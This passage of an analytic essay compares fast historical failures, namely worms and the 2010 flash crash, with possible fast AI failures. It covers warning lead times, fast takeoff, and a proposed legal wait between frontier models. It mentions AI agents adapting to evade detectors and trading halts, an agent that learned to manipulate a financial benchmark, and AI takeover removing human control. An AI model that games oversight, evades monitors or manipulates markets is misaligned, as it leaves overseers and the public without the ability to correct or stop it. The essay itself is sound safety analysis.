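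The precedents may also make stopping AI look easier than it would be. Slammer did not change its behaviour when sites began to filter it, and the program selling E-minis did not try to get around the pause. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), AI agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit a crisis like the flash crash, and might set one off deliberately. Hammond and colleagues cite some laboratory evidence for this, an experiment in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

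The people who altered WannaCry to get around Hutchins's domain took days, whereas an AI agent might adapt while the failure was still under way. Adapting can also make an attack less effective. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, traders could change their spoofing to escape better and better detectors, but the disguised spoofing misled the market less. A detector can therefore reduce the harm even from spoofing it fails to catch.

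Adaptation also makes it harder to decide how much to disclose. Exchanges publish their rules for halts so that the owners of trading programs can plan for them. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring and oversight from the agents in their proposed market to prevent gaming, but this would make it harder for honest owners to prepare for a halt. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what happens during a halt and how trading resumes, but keep some of the warning signs secret.

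The hardest objection to answer is that after every precedent, people outside the failure still had the power to repair machines, reopen markets and write new rules. An AI takeover would by definition remove that power, so worms and market crashes provide no evidence of what would happen after one. The comparison holds much better for failures that leave governments and companies in charge, such as a crash caused by trading agents.

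In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that its effects will arrive as fast. They argue that the pace of those effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents will spread slowly if they are expensive to fit into existing work, but they warn that if common standards make this cheap, adoption could suddenly speed up and outpace safety measures.

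Slow adoption would give people more time to see a danger coming, but it would not necessarily slow the failure itself. In Chin's reading of the flash crash, years of gradual adoption ended in a collapse that took minutes.

### A fast takeoff and a fast failure

Researchers call a rapid rise in AI capability a fast takeoff. It might happen if AI systems became good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then built better ones still. A fast takeoff would give people less warning before a failure, while fast action by an AI system would give them less time to respond once the failure had started.

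Discussions of AI often conflate how quickly a system could become dangerous with how quickly it could act. Grey and Segerie warn that AI could go from human level to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, making existing safeguards obsolete. They also warn that a superintelligent system could attack infrastructure worldwide within hours, while people need days or weeks to understand a threat and coordinate. Either could be true without the other, just as the Slammer and Witty worms both spread quickly even though defenders had much more warning of one than the other.

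A simple model shows what a takeoff changes. Suppose that capability doubles every d months, that a usable warning sign appears at level w, and that a catastrophic failure becomes possible at level D. The warning lead is then at least

d × log₂(D/w)

If the warning sign appears when capability is at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings remain. That gives people two years if capability doubles every 12 months, but only two months if it doubles every month, which is less than half the time US regulators took to publish their final report on the flash crash. The formula does not cover how long the failure itself would last. Capability is also not a single quantity. A sign that appears only at the dangerous level guarantees no lead time, however slowly capability grows.

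Expert opinion on takeoff concerns only how much warning people would have before superintelligence. In surveys that Bostrom reported in 2014, AI researchers gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years. Bostrom thought a short gap was more likely than they did. The surveys are old, and they did not cover how quickly a dangerous system would act.

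Each interval also needs its own remedies. Frazier describes a proposal by the economist Andrew Lo for large institutions to send regulators encrypted reports of their activity. This would lengthen the warning lead by letting regulators spot dangerous trends earlier, without exposing any firm's secrets. Albert Kyle, who studied the flash crash, wants exchanges where every order trades gradually, up to a maximum speed, which would lengthen the reaction window. The selling program in the flash crash averaged about 2,600 E-minis a minute during the fall, whereas selling all 75,000 evenly over a normal trading day of six and a half hours would have meant about 190 a minute.

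### A wait between models

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a delay that would protect the warning lead, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training.

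In the model above, each wait adds its full length to the warning lead. If the sign of danger appeared two models before the dangerous one, two waits would add 120 to 180 days, and a two-month lead would become six to eight months. Waits help most in a fast takeoff, because a developer whose models take years to improve would have that time anyway.

The precedents suggest roughly what people can do in 60 to 90 days. After the flash crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares well within that time, but regulators took much longer to explain the crash. Such a wait is therefore probably long enough to run prepared tests and install a known safeguard, but too short to explain behaviour that nobody has seen before. People might also miss a fault as well hidden as Stuxnet in that time.

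David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover, and large companies can afford tests and evaluators more easily than small ones. A delay could still make AI safer, but the conflict of interest suggests that somebody other than the developers should decide which models count as much stronger.

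The plan also has to specify what happens if evaluators find a problem on the last day. A trading halt can end on schedule because buyers and sellers have had time to send new orders, but a wait between models achieves little if it ends while a serious question remains open. The wait therefore depends heavily on the government's power to block training. It would also not slow a model already in use. An AI agent that began to cause damage on the first day could still do most of it within minutes, unless its operator had already installed a way to stop it.
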